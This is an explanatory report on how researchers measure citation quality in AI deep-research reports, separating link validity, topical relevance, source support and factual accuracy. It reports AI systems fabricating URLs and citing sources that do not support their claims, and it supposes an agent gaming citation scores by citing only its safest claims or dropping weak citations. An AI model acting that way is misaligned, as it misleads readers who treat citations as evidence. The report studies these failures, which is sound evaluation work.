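# Link validity, topical relevance and factual accuracy as separate measures of citation quality in AI-generated reports

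## Three questions to ask of a citation

Deep research agents are AI systems that run many web searches, read the pages they find and write a long report in which most statements link to a source. Researchers judge these links by three separate measures. Link validity is whether the link leads to a page that a reader can open. Topical relevance is whether the page is about the same subject as the statement. Source support is whether the page states or implies the statement. All three are separate from truth, because a statement can be true or false whatever the page says.

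A citation can do well on some of these questions and fail badly on others. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave AI agents tools for searching the medical literature and asked them open research questions. When asked about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines, one model wrote that efficacy had stayed at about 91% against symptomatic COVID-19. It cited PMID 34407296, an article number in PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers. The number is real, but it leads to an ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine.

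The efficacy figure was roughly right. *COVID-19 Vaccines in Children*, a review of the trial evidence, reports an efficacy of 91.3% (95% confidence interval 89.0 to 93.2) for the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine over six months of follow-up in people without an earlier infection. The model also named the correct trial, but the identifier it gave led to a different paper. A program that tests whether links work would pass this citation, and a fact-checker who looked up the efficacy figure would pass the claim, but the citation would fail a reader who opened the paper to learn about the trial.

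The ophthalmology paper was not an isolated case. Of the 4,863 identifiers that the models in Jeong's audit produced, only 0.7% pointed to no record. Among those that led to a real record, 15.9% led to one that did not support the claim, according to a judge (a language model that reads the source and gives a verdict). A judge from a different model family put the share at 10.6%, so the exact rate is uncertain. The ophthalmology paper is a clear case, though, because a human reader who checked a sample of 50 citations without seeing the models' verdicts also rejected it.

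### What a reader may infer from a link

A deep research agent turns a user's question into searches, reads some of the results, and searches again based on what it found. After several rounds, it writes up the answer. OpenAI's developer guide *Deep research* describes models that can work through hundreds of sources for one report.

Some systems split this work among several agents. In Anthropic's Research feature, as The Decoder describes it, a lead agent plans a strategy and launches several sub-agents that search in parallel. The sub-agents condense their findings for the lead agent, according to Anthropic's account, quoted in Willison (2025). ZenML's *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude* adds that a separate agent inserts the citations once the research is over. In that design, a sentence may rest on a summary of a page, and its link may be added in a later step,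 after the sentence was produced. Each handover could introduce a mismatch between a claim and its source, and the reader sees only the finished sentence and its link.

Companies encourage a generous reading of that link. OpenAI said in its launch announcement, *Introducing deep research*, that clear citations make it "easy to reference and verify the information". Users seem to accept this reading. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) write that users treat the citations as evidence.

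By scholarly convention, readers are entitled to expect that a cited source supports the sentence it is attached to, and it is fair to hold an AI-written report to the same standard. But a link alone doesn't show that the report meets it. Before clicking, the reader knows only that the system placed an address next to a claim. Once a page loads, the reader knows that the address is real. To learn more, the reader has to read the page, and even a careful reading establishes only what the source contains, so the reader must still decide whether to believe it.

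### One claim, four citations

Suppose a report contains the sentence "About 12,000 vehicles a day crossed the Kellmouth Bridge in 2019." The bridge and the pages below are invented. Here are four citations the sentence might have.

- The link goes to an address on the county's website, and the server returns a "page not found" error. The citation fails on link validity.
- The link opens a page with the opening hours of Kellmouth's public library. The link is valid, but the citation fails on topical relevance (and on source support as well).
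- The link opens a history of the Kellmouth Bridge, with the architect, the year of construction and a long passage on the repairs of 2019, but no traffic count. The page is on topic and the citation fails on source support. It would fail in the same way if the page gave a count of 4,000.
- The link opens the county's traffic survey, which gives 12,000 vehicles a day for 2019. The citation passes all three tests. Unfortunately the roadside sensor was counting every lorry twice, and the real number was nearer 9,000. The citation is faultless and the claim is false.

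A busy reader is most likely to miss the problem with the bridge history. A dead link or a page about a library is obviously a bad citation. But a history of the bridge seems likely to include a traffic count, and only someone who reads all of it will find out that it doesn't.

### Why the three tests are not a ladder

Reports should record separately whether a citation's link works, whether its source is on topic and whether the source supports the claim, because a citation can fail an easier test while its source would pass a harder one. A single score for the hardest test passed would hide that failure. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), which applies all three tests to the same citations, calls them an "increasing hierarchy of verification difficulty". That is a fair description of the effort involved, since a program can test a link without a language model,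 while judging support means comparing the claim with the text of the page.

The dead link to the county's website may have led to the traffic survey when the agent read it, and the county may have reorganised its site a month later. In that case, the page did support the claim, even though the link is now dead. Rao and colleagues call such an address a stale URL. They distinguish it from a hallucinated or fabricated URL, one that never led to a page, by searching for old copies in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. For OpenAI's deep research agent, 65% of the dead links were stale. An archived copy shows only that some page existed, not that it supported the claim. Paywalls cause a similar problem, because the link test that Onweller and colleagues use gives a zero to a page that blocks access, even if a subscriber could open it and find the claim there.

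The sensible verdict on support in such cases is "unverifiable", because nobody has read the source and so nobody can say that it lacks the claim. This differs from reading the bridge history and finding no traffic count. A study that labels both "unsupported" combines two kinds of failure with different causes.

A page can also support a claim without being about the claim's topic. For example, an obituary of a county engineer might be mostly about a career in drainage but mention in one sentence that 12,000 vehicles a day were crossing the Kellmouth Bridge in 2019. The obituary would support a claim about that figure, even though it isn't about bridge traffic. This happens easily with long pages, since an annual report or a set of council minutes may contain the one sentence a writer needs among many on other subjects.

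Topical relevance, as used here, depends on the subject of the page, so the obituary is not topically relevant even though it contains the fact in question. The word "relevant" can also reasonably describe any page that contains the fact, but in that sense every page that supports a claim would be relevant by definition.

Factual accuracy is also separate from the quality of the source. The vaccine figure was about right even though its source was useless, while the bridge figure was wrong despite a perfect source.

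### Where the distinction comes from

The idea of checking a statement against its source, without judging whether the statement is true, predates deep research agents. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) formally defined it under the name "Attributable to Identified Sources" (AIS). A statement *s* is attributable to a passage *P* if an ordinary hearer would agree to the sentence "According to *P*, *s*".

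One example is the claim that George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The passage gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968. It doesn't state his age, but a reader can work it out from the dates and would agree that, according to the passage, he was 25. The definition of source support therefore has to include what a page implies. The statement must also be complete enough to test. "He was 25 years old" can't be tested until the reader knows who "he" is and what date is meant.

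Rashkin and colleagues chose not to judge whether statements are factual. They assumed the source is a suitable reference and left the assessment of its quality to other measures.

Two studies from 2023 turned this test into scores for whole answers. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had 34 people assess the answers of four search products of the time: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. Citation recall is the share of statements about the world that their citations together fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Both are needed, because a system that cited every page on the web after every sentence would have high recall and very low precision. A citation that supports only part of its statement still counts towards precision if the statement's citations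 together support all of it and no single one does.

For products of early 2023, the averages were 51.5% for recall and 74.5% for precision. Those figures are now of historical interest, but the definitions are still used.

Liu and colleagues took the term "verifiability" from Wikipedia, whose policy requires that sources support what its articles state, and they warned that verifiability is not the same as factuality. One of their examples also shows that a supported answer may not be useful. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution from the pages it cited. Precision was high because the pages supported the sentences, but the sentences didn't answer the question.

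Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, replaced the human assessors with an entailment model, a classifier that decides whether one text follows from another. Write φ(*p*, *s*) = 1 if the model finds that statement *s* follows from passage *p*, and 0 if it does not. A statement with a set of citations *C* has a recall of 1 when φ(all passages in *C* joined together, *s*) = 1. A citation *c* in that set counts as "irrelevant" when two conditions hold:

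- φ(*c*, *s*) = 0, so the passage does not support the statement by itself;
- φ(the other passages in *C*, *s*) = 1, so the rest support it without help.

This sense of "irrelevant" doesn't depend on topic. A passage on exactly the right subject can be irrelevant, but the engineer's obituary can't be, because it supports the claim by itself. Studies use the same word for two different properties, so anyone comparing them has to check which one each study means.

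Gao and colleagues also scored the correctness of answers separately, by comparing them with reference answers. On one set of questions, ChatGPT gave 40.4% of the expected short answers when it wrote from retrieved passages, and 38.3% when it answered from memory and a separate step attached the best-matching passages afterwards. Citation recall was 73.6% with the first method and 26.7% with the second, so the second method's answers were nearly as accurate but mostly unsupported by their citations. Jeong's vaccine case shows a similar gap between correctness and citation support.

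The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes later proposals for refining the measurement of support, such as using large language models as judges in place of entailment models and scoring each small claim inside a sentence separately. The 2023 work did not score topical relevance or link validity separately. Liu and colleagues put a page on the wrong subject and a page that contradicts the statement into the same category, "no support". Gao and colleagues used a fixed collection of passages, so no link could go dead.

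Onweller and colleagues measured these properties separately. Their program splits a report into pairs of one claim and one source cited for it, fetches the page behind each link, and gives every pair three yes-or-no scores. "Link Works" corresponds to link validity and "Relevant Content" to topical relevance. Leading models did worst on the third score, "Fact Check", with between 39% and 77%, compared with more than 80% on relevance and 94% on links. The paper reports "Fact Check" as factual accuracy, but it measures source support, because the judge compares the claim only with the cited page. The vaccine claim would therefore score zero, and the miscounted traffic on the Kellmouth Bridge would score one.

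## Pairing each claim with its citation

Before scoring a report's citations, an evaluator has to break the report into claim–citation pairs. This takes judgment, because a link marks only a place in the text and seldom shows how much of the surrounding text relies on the source. Two evaluators who decide this differently can give the same report very different scores, even if they agree about what every cited page says.

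### From Markdown to a list of pairs

Onweller and colleagues build the list with a parser, a program that follows fixed rules and uses no language model, so the same report always yields the same pairs. The agents write in Markdown, a plain-text format that uses brackets, asterisks and similar marks for links, bold type and headings. The parser works as follows:

1. It makes line endings and spacing uniform.
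2. It removes blocks of computer code. A bracketed number in code usually picks an item from a list, and the parser could mistake it for a citation.
3. It builds a syntax tree, a representation of the document as parts nested inside other parts, such as a link inside a paragraph.
4. It collects the citations from the tree. It recognises bracketed numbers, footnote marks, links attached to words and bare web addresses, and it expands a range such as "1–3" into three citations.
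5. It puts the web addresses into a standard form and merges duplicates, so the program fetches a page only once even if the report cites it ten times.
6. It splits the text into sentences.
7. It assigns sources to sentences. A citation at the end of a passage also applies to all the uncited sentences before it in that passage. Onweller and colleagues call this "backward attribution".

A sentence with three citations becomes three pairs.

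The parser can miss citations in a format it doesn't recognise, such as an author and year in the text with the URL only in a bibliography. Onweller and colleagues reduced this risk by telling the agents which format to use. Even so, three open-source models produced valid citations for only 17% to 40% of queries. Some of the failures may be reports that cited their sources in the wrong format.

### How far back a link reaches

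Backward attribution reflects a real habit. When Ning, Coelho and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearchGym*, inspected reports from commercial systems by hand, they found that a citation often served a whole section and not a specific claim. But the rule is still a guess about any particular link. Take this invented passage, which ends with a link to the county's traffic survey:

> The Kellmouth Bridge opened in 1931. It replaced a ferry. The county repaired its deck in 2019. About 12,000 vehicles a day crossed it that year.

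Suppose the survey gives the traffic count but nothing about the bridge's history. Backward attribution produces four pairs, only one of them supported. An evaluator who counts only the sentence with the link gets one supported pair and three uncited sentences. The table also shows the result for a page that supports all four sentences.

| Rule | Page supports only the last sentence | Page supports all four | Sentences counted as cited |
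|---|---|---|---|
| Backward attribution | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Linked sentence only | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 4 |

Counting only the linked sentence gives a perfect support score in both cases, so it can't distinguish a page that supports the whole passage from one that supports a quarter of it. Backward attribution does distinguish them, but it may penalize the agent for a claim the agent never made, that the survey covers the ferry. It also gives more weight to links that follow long passages, so if the survey's link were dead, it would appear in four of the parser's pairs instead of one.

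Onweller and colleagues report no test of how often the rule pairs a claim with the right source, and no scores under a different rule. Some of the low support scores they found could therefore come from pairing errors. If agents that search more also write more sentences before each link, the rule could also explain part of the drop in support they found at greater search depth.

Backward attribution also assigns a link only to text that comes before it. Ning and colleagues reproduce a report on used-car prices by GPT-Researcher, an open-source agent. One sentence gives the price rises for SUVs and trucks and links to an article on the car site Carscoops. The next sentence says that used electric cars have become cheaper, and it has no link. The Carscoops headline reports exactly that, but the rule can't assign the link to this sentence because the link comes first. The sentence ends a bullet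 point, and the next bullet ends with a link to a different site. Onweller and colleagues don't specify where a "passage" ends, and if it can run across bullets, the parser would assign the sentence to that other site.

Other studies try to avoid the guess. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for research reports, traces claims back through the other claims they depend on to a citation. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, train an agent to put tags around the exact words that a source is cited for. This works only for agents that write the tags, so it doesn't help audit a commercial product that places a bare link after a paragraph.

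### Extraction by a language model

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, give the job to a language model. Their method, FACT, has three steps:

- The model reads the report and lists its separate statements, each with the address cited for it.
- It looks for statements that share an address and describe exactly the same fact, and keeps one of them.
- It reads each cited page and decides whether the page supports the statement.

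A language model can handle citation styles that no one wrote a rule for. It can also use context to replace "it" in the Kellmouth passage with the name of the bridge and "that year" with 2019, whereas the parser passes on "It replaced a ferry" unchanged.

A model extracting claims may leave one out, merge two or reword one. For example, dropping "about" from "about 12,000" makes the claim stricter than the one in the report. These errors are hard to detect later. Du and colleagues compared the model's verdicts with human ones on 100 pairs and found agreement above 90%, but the sample contained only extracted pairs, so it could not include claims the model had overlooked. In Jeong's audit of medical citations, an extraction fault left about 11% of the snippets with no claim to judge.

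The second step, merging duplicate pairs, also changes the score. Suppose a report gives the same wrong figure in its summary, main text and conclusion, with the same link each time, and makes three other claims that their sources support. Without merging, 3 of 6 pairs are supported. FACT keeps one copy of the wrong figure, so 3 of 4 are supported. Merging is useful for FACT's other measure, the average number of supported pairs per report, because otherwise an agent could raise its count by repeating supported claims. But a reader who sees the wrong figure three times may prefer the score without merging.

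### Checking every sentence against every source

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, separate what a report cites from what its sources contain. They record each in a table with one row per statement and one column per source. In the citation matrix *C*, the cell *C*(*i*, *j*) is 1 if statement *i* cites source *j*, and 0 otherwise. In the factual-support matrix *S*, the cell *S*(*i*, *j*) is 1 if a language model finds that source *j* supports statement *i*, whether or not the report cites it there. Two scores follow, with sums over all cells:

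- citation accuracy = Σ *C*(*i*, *j*) × *S*(*i*, *j*) ÷ Σ *C*(*i*, *j*), the share of citations whose source supports the statement;
- citation thoroughness = Σ *C*(*i*, *j*) × *S*(*i*, *j*) ÷ Σ *S*(*i*, *j*), the share of all possible correct citations that the report actually makes.

The paper's worked example has seven statements, five sources and seven citations. Four of the citations are correct, so accuracy is 4/7. The support matrix contains ten matches between a statement and a source, and the correct citations cover four of them, so thoroughness is 4/10. Of the six statements relevant to the user's question, one has no supporting source, so the unsupported share is 1/6.

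The matrices also separate two errors that look the same in a list of pairs. In the example, no source in the report supports statement 3, which cites two of them. Statement 6 cites a source that doesn't support it, but another source in the report does, so the system had evidence and linked to the wrong page. FACT and the parser would record both statements as unsupported by their citations.

In the Kellmouth passage, only one sentence has the link, so citation accuracy is 1/1 whether the survey supports one sentence or all four. The other scores differ between these cases. If the survey supports only the last sentence, the other three are unsupported. If it supports all four, none is unsupported, but thoroughness falls to 1/4 because the report could have correctly placed the link after every sentence.

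Reports from GPT-5's deep research mode averaged about 142 statements and 18 sources. Checking every statement against every source in a report of that size would require more than 2,500 verdicts, compared with about 200 for only the cited pairs, at the observed rate of 1.4 citations per statement.

The matrices also leave out some sources, because Narayanan Venkit and colleagues could not retrieve roughly 15% of the web addresses and excluded them from the calculations. A statement whose only good source is behind a paywall can therefore appear unsupported when it should be counted as unverifiable. The unsupported share also covers only sentences that a language model has marked as relevant rather than filler. For Gemini's deep research mode, the language model marked 12.4% of sentences as relevant, or about three in an average answer of 24. If it wrongly marked a substantive sentence as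 filler, that sentence could not affect the unsupported share.

### Several facts in one sentence, several sources for one fact

The used-car report's sentence about SUVs and trucks contains three claims: SUV prices rose 3.5%, truck prices rose 0.9%, and these rises reflect what buyers prefer. Suppose the cited page gives both figures but doesn't explain them. A judge that has to accept or reject the whole sentence should reject it and score it 0. Ning and colleagues would score it 0.5 for partial support. An evaluator who first split the sentence into its three claims would find two of them supported.

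Splitting a sentence shows which part of it failed. Ning and colleagues mention two earlier methods, FActScore and SAFE, that break a text into "atomic" claims, each containing a single fact. But a sentence with five facts then counts five times as much as a sentence with one. Splitting can also lose part of what a sentence claims. If "traffic fell because the toll rose" becomes "traffic fell" and "the toll rose", a page that reports both changes will support both pieces, even if it gives no cause.

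The position of a link within a compound sentence can show which fact it is cited for. Du and colleagues lose some of this information when they test chatbots with web search, because they move citation markers to the ends of sentences to give all reports the same format. If a sentence had one source after each half, both now come at the end, and the extraction model has to match each source to its half.

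The opposite problem arises when a claim needs more than one source. For example, the sentence "Traffic on the Kellmouth Bridge doubled between 1999 and 2019" might link to the surveys for those two years. The surveys prove the claim only when read together, because each gives a figure for one year. A method that judges each source alone will record two failures for this well-sourced sentence. Onweller and colleagues, FACT and DeepTRACE all judge sources this way. This is a serious limitation for research reports, since much of their purpose is to compare and combine sources.

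One remedy is to combine the cited texts and judge them together, as Gao and colleagues did in 2023 and Zhu and colleagues do now. A set of citations can then pass because of one good source, even if the rest are useless, so the evaluator also needs a test like Gao and colleagues' for "irrelevant" citations.

### Claims with no citation

Link validity, topical relevance and source support are all measured on pairs of a claim and its citation, so uncited claims don't count towards any of them. An agent could make a hundred claims, cite a source for only the safest one and score 100% on all three measures. It could also raise its scores by deleting its weakest citations, which would make the report harder to check. Du and colleagues give a report with no pairs an accuracy of 0, but a single supported citation would raise that to 100%.

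Backward attribution catches some of these claims by pairing them with a citation. In the Kellmouth passage, it treats the three sentences without links as cited but unsupported. It can't pair claims in a paragraph with no links. *ReportBench* (2025), which tests agents on academic survey topics, uses a separate procedure to verify statements without citations.

Ning and colleagues define citation recall as *N*<sub>cited</sub> ÷ *N*<sub>total</sub>, the number of claims with at least one citation divided by the total number of claims. To count all claims, they tell a language model to list every factual or argumentative claim in the report and leave the source field empty where there is no link. FACT lists only statements with a cited URL, so this total can't be calculated from its output.

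Recall in this sense measures only whether a claim has a link. Perplexity's deep research model had a recall of 99.2%, but its links often failed to support its claims. Its citation precision, the average support score of its cited claims, was 55.7%. GPT-Researcher had a slightly lower recall, 94.3%, and a precision of 89.1%. OpenAI's GPT-4 search model scored about 56% on recall and 58% on precision. These are 2025 systems, and newer ones may do better.

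Recall also depends heavily on what counts as a claim. In DeepTRACE's tests, Perplexity's deep research mode produced only about 0.2 citations per sentence across all sentences, but DeepTRACE's filter marked only 22.5% of those sentences as relevant. If most of the citations were in the relevant sentences, this result could be compatible with a recall of 99.2%. The comparison is only rough because the studies used different questions, and Narayanan Venkit and colleagues collected answers through a browser while Ning and colleagues used Perplexity's programming interface.

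Other studies define "citation recall" more strictly. Liu and colleagues also require the cited source to support the claim, as do Zhu and colleagues, who add a rule for uncited claims. A language model decides whether an uncited claim needs a citation. The claim scores 0 if it does, and 1 if it is a transition or a summary of points already cited. This avoids penalising an agent for leaving "The next section turns to costs" without a source, but an agent could raise its average by adding more such sentences.

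## Checking whether the link works

Link tests pass some links to pages that lack the cited content and fail some links that a reader could open. Published failure rates depend heavily on how each study handles these cases.

### From request to verdict

When a program requests a web page, the server's reply begins with a three-digit status code. Codes in the 200s mean success, those in the 300s redirect the program to another address, and those in the 400s and 500s signal errors. A 404 means "not found", 410 "gone", 403 "forbidden" and 429 "too many requests". A careful check has five steps:

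1. Request the page. Rao and colleagues start with a HEAD request, which asks for the status code without the page itself, and send an ordinary request if the server rejects it.
2. Read the status code, after following any redirects.
3. If the request fails, try again. Onweller and colleagues allow five retries, five seconds apart. *Losing My Revolution* (2012), a study of links shared on social media, repeated its requests over a week to rule out temporary faults.
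4. If the site turns away a simple script, open the page in a real browser that a program controls. The browser also runs JavaScript, the code that many pages need in order to load their text.
5. If the page still seems to be missing, look for a copy in the Wayback Machine, to tell a stale URL from a fabricated one.

Few studies take all five steps, and studies interpret the codes differently. Onweller and colleagues score a link 1 if it returns accessible content and 0 if the request ends in an error, a timeout or a block. Rao and colleagues call errors and timeouts "non-resolving" but make an exception for 403, because that code usually means a site is blocking automated programs. Their link checker, urlhealth, however, searches the archive only after a 404 and labels every other error "unknown". Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*,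 use a similar rule but also search the archive after a 410.

| Response | Onweller and colleagues | Rao and colleagues, main study | urlhealth | Amani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 404 | 0 | stale or fabricated | stale or fabricated | stale or fabricated |
| 410 | 0 | stale or fabricated | unknown | stale or fabricated |
| 403 | 0 | not a failure | unknown | unknown |
| 429, server error or timeout | 0 | stale or fabricated | unknown | unknown |

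A journal article behind a bot-blocker can therefore fail one study's test but not the other's. Rao and colleagues tested web addresses that three models had gathered for questions in 32 fields. In architecture, 5.5% of the addresses did not resolve, one of the lowest rates of any field, but another 21% to 25%, depending on the model, returned a 403. If those responses scored 0, more than a quarter of the architecture links would fail, and the field could look like one of the worst.

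Onweller and colleagues use a program that can run JavaScript, so it may get past some of these blocks. That would help explain why GPT-5.4 scored 100% on links under the stricter rule. Another possibility is that the program sometimes accepted a block page as content.

### Working links that appear dead

Paywalls, rate limits and bot-blockers all cause working links to fail the check. To see how often, Rao and colleagues took 600 addresses that urlhealth had labelled "unknown" and opened them in an automated browser. Among those that had returned a 403, 0.3% were dead, compared with 0.9% for a 429. Failed connections were much more ambiguous, since 47.7% of those addresses were dead.

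These figures need some care because 83.8% of the 403 addresses still showed a paywall, bot check or similar barrier in the browser. Rao and colleagues counted them as "not dead" because the site was clearly operating. But such a barrier shows only that the site exists. If an agent invented the address of an article on a publisher's site, the bot check might appear before the server looked for the article.

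How researchers count links to a single website can change a model's score. Reddit, which limits how often a program can request pages, accounted for 18.2% of the addresses that GPT-5.1 gathered. Rao and colleagues opened some of the Reddit addresses individually, found that they worked, and counted all 15,273 as working. This gave GPT-5.1 a non-resolving rate of 8.5%. The rate would have been 10.4% if they had excluded the Reddit addresses and 26.7% if they had counted them all as failures.

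The best label for a blocked page is "unknown", reported separately in the results. Counting the page as dead penalizes the agent for the site's access policy, while omitting it without comment hides how many links could not be checked.

### Dead links that appear to work

A server can also return 200, the code for "OK", without returning the page that the report cites. The Library of Congress (2022) ran 217 addresses from one of its web collections through a status checker and called the codes "frequently misleading". A 200 shows that some website is online at the address, but the domain may have changed hands since someone cited it.

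Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, measured how common such false passes are. In October 2026, Zhang fetched pages from popular websites, from lists that sites publish for AI systems, and from the sources cited in a research dataset. Of the pages that returned 200 to a simple program, 20.9% lacked their main content, according to a language model that labelled the responses. A second model reviewed a sample and found that the first had been somewhat too strict. On the part of the data that the sample covered, the estimate fell from 25.5% to 20.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 13.3% to 27.7%. The program received several things in place of the content:

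- an empty frame with menus and a footer, whose text would load only after JavaScript ran;
- a bot check or a notice refusing access;
- an error message sent with the code for success, known as a "soft 404", or the site's home page in place of a missing article;
- a placeholder on a domain that nobody was using.

Zhang also requested a path of 16 random characters on each website. No such page existed, but 13.1% of the sites that answered returned a 200 (success) status code. An agent could invent an address on any of these sites and pass a check that reads only the status code. Some of the responses were ordinary home pages or listings, so they would also pass a check that reads the text.

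Identifiers for scholarly papers can also lead to the wrong work, as with the PubMed number that led from a vaccine claim to an ophthalmology study. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, checked the bibliographies of 50 survey papers on language models and found 30 references to real works whose identifiers belonged to different works. All 30 identifiers resolved, so a link test would have passed them.

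Finally, a page may have changed since the agent read it. Zhang checked claims whose supporting passages researchers had recorded in 2023 against the live pages. Among pages that still loaded properly, 5.8% no longer supported the claim. When Zhang treated every 200 response as the real page, the figure rose to 21.9%, but most of the apparent changes were bot checks, error pages and empty frames. If the link test wrongly passes such a page, the claim can then wrongly fail the test of source support. For example, a judge looking for a traffic count finds only "checking your browser" and marks the claim unsupported instead of unverifiable.

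Simple rules catch many of these cases. Zhang's best combination flags a response if it has fewer than 930 characters of text, if the server redirected the request to the home page, or if the text resembles the site's answer to a random address. In the reviewed sample, the combination caught 86% of the unusable responses and wrongly flagged about 6% of the usable ones. The 86% includes the random addresses, which are easier to catch. For actual pages, the figure was 79%.

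Checking links in a browser helps but is slow. The typical page took 19.7 seconds in the browser and 1.6 seconds with the simple program. In a simulation, opening only the flagged pages in a browser took an average of 5.8 seconds per page, compared with 20.6 seconds for opening all of them. This approach also recovered slightly more usable content, because some pages load for a simple program but fail in an automated browser.

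### How often links fail

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published that March, reports that 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages and that more than half of Gemini's responses contained fabricated or broken links. Grok 2 tended to link to the publisher's home page instead of the article, and those links would pass a test that only checks whether a page loads.

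The researchers had chosen excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article within the first three results, so link rot, the gradual disappearance of web pages, probably does not explain most of these errors. But these tools had to identify an article from a fragment, whereas a deep research agent normally cites pages it has just found. The researchers also ran each query only once, and Grok 3 was still in beta.

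Rao and colleagues tested links on a larger scale in two datasets. The first consists of answers that Du and colleagues had collected from AI systems for the 100 questions of DeepResearch Bench. Rao and colleagues analysed ten of these systems. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links did not resolve, and 3% to 13% had no archived copy and so counted as fabricated.

| System | Links | Non-resolving | Fabricated | Stale |
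|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
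| GPT-4o mini search preview | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

The paper gives a total of 53,090 links for the ten systems, but the counts in its table add up to 23,269. The larger number may include links from the 13 systems that Rao and colleagues left out of the analysis. The percentages come from the individual counts, so this discrepancy doesn't affect them.

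Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents fabricate a larger share of their links than models that run a simpler search, with pooled rates of 10.7% and 4.8%. However, they tested only two such agents, and Gemini's supplied 73% of the links from those two. OpenAI's agent fabricated 3.5% of its links, which is below the average for the simpler systems. One agent's poor result is weak evidence about deep research agents in general. Systems that produced more links did not have more reliable ones.

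For the second set, Rao and colleagues asked three newer models questions from ExpertQA, a collection written by specialists in 32 fields. Of the 168,021 addresses they collected, 8.2% did not resolve. The rate was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the OpenAI and Anthropic models, the researchers took the addresses from the search tools' results rather than the finished answers. The rates for those two models therefore describe the pages available to them, which may differ from the links a reader would see.

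Rates also varied by field, from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, though the theology estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 8.1% to 14.6%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the widest range, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. Rao and colleagues suggest that medical pages move or disappear as clinical guidelines change. GPT-5.1's rate in medicine was 7.1%, lower than its overall rate, although they describe medicine as a problem for all three models.

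Amani and colleagues found fewer fabricated links in everyday use. They studied chat histories donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and ran some of the users' prompts through the companies' APIs. In both cases, only 1% to 2% of the cited links counted as fabricated. This doesn't show that newer models have solved the problem, because the histories include answers from older models, most of the conversations were not deep research, and only links that returned a 404 or 410 error could be counted as fabricated.

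### Stale or fabricated

Stale and fabricated URLs have different causes and remedies. An agent that fabricates a URL probably composed it from patterns in its training data or in pages it had read. Its developer could prevent this by allowing it to cite only URLs it has opened. A stale URL suggests that the agent found a real page through an outdated search index, or that the page disappeared after the agent read it. A fresher index would help in the first case, and saving a copy of each page would help in the second.

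Rao and colleagues apply this reasoning to the systems in the table. Most of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent were stale, which they interpret as a sign of genuine retrieval. Together, the four GPT models produced about 110 dead links, none of which had an archived copy. Rao and colleagues consider this consistent with addresses that didn't come from search results, though they couldn't inspect the systems to confirm it.

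This interpretation depends on the Wayback Machine's coverage. If the archive never saved a real page that later died, the test counts its URL as fabricated, as a footnote in Rao and colleagues' paper acknowledges. Gaps in the archive therefore raise the measured fabricated rates. Yet the paper describes these rates as lower bounds, partly because gaps could make a fabricated URL look stale. That would happen only if the archive did hold something at that address, such as a saved soft 404.

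A simple formula shows both errors. Let *f* be the true share of links that are fabricated and *s* the true share that are stale. Let *c* be the fraction of stale URLs that have an archived copy, and *a* the fraction of fabricated URLs for which the archive nevertheless holds something. Then:

measured fabricated rate = *f*(1 − *a*) + *s*(1 − *c*)

The measured fabricated rate is a lower bound only if dead pages missing from the archive are no more common than fabricated addresses for which the archive holds a page. If the archive held 80% of dead pages and nothing at any fabricated address, the true stale rate for OpenAI's deep research agent would be 6.6% ÷ 0.8, or about 8.3%. Its fabricated rate would then be about 1.9%, roughly half the published 3.5%. The fabricated rate for Gemini's deep research agent would fall proportionally much less, from 13.3% to 12.0%, and the rates for the GPT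 models wouldn't change because they had no stale links.

Nobody has measured *c* for the pages that these systems cite, but there is evidence that the gaps are substantial. *Who and What Links to the Internet Archive* (2013) examined addresses that visitors had requested from the Wayback Machine but it didn't hold. About 25% of those requested by people, and 33% of those requested by automated programs, were live on the web at the time.

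The Internet Archive's coverage of news sites may since have become worse. Fortune (2026) reports that 241 sites, including the *New York Times* and *USA Today*, block the archive's crawler, largely because they worry about AI companies using the archived text. According to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*, a search for pages of the *Des Moines Register* returns a notice that the address "has been excluded from the Wayback Machine". If the newspaper deleted an article, a link to it could therefore look fabricated. Nieman Lab found that snapshots of 100 news home pages fell by 87% between two periods of 2025, according to Gizmodo. That count is weak evidence about individual articles, but the archive's director confirmed that some of its collecting projects had broken down.

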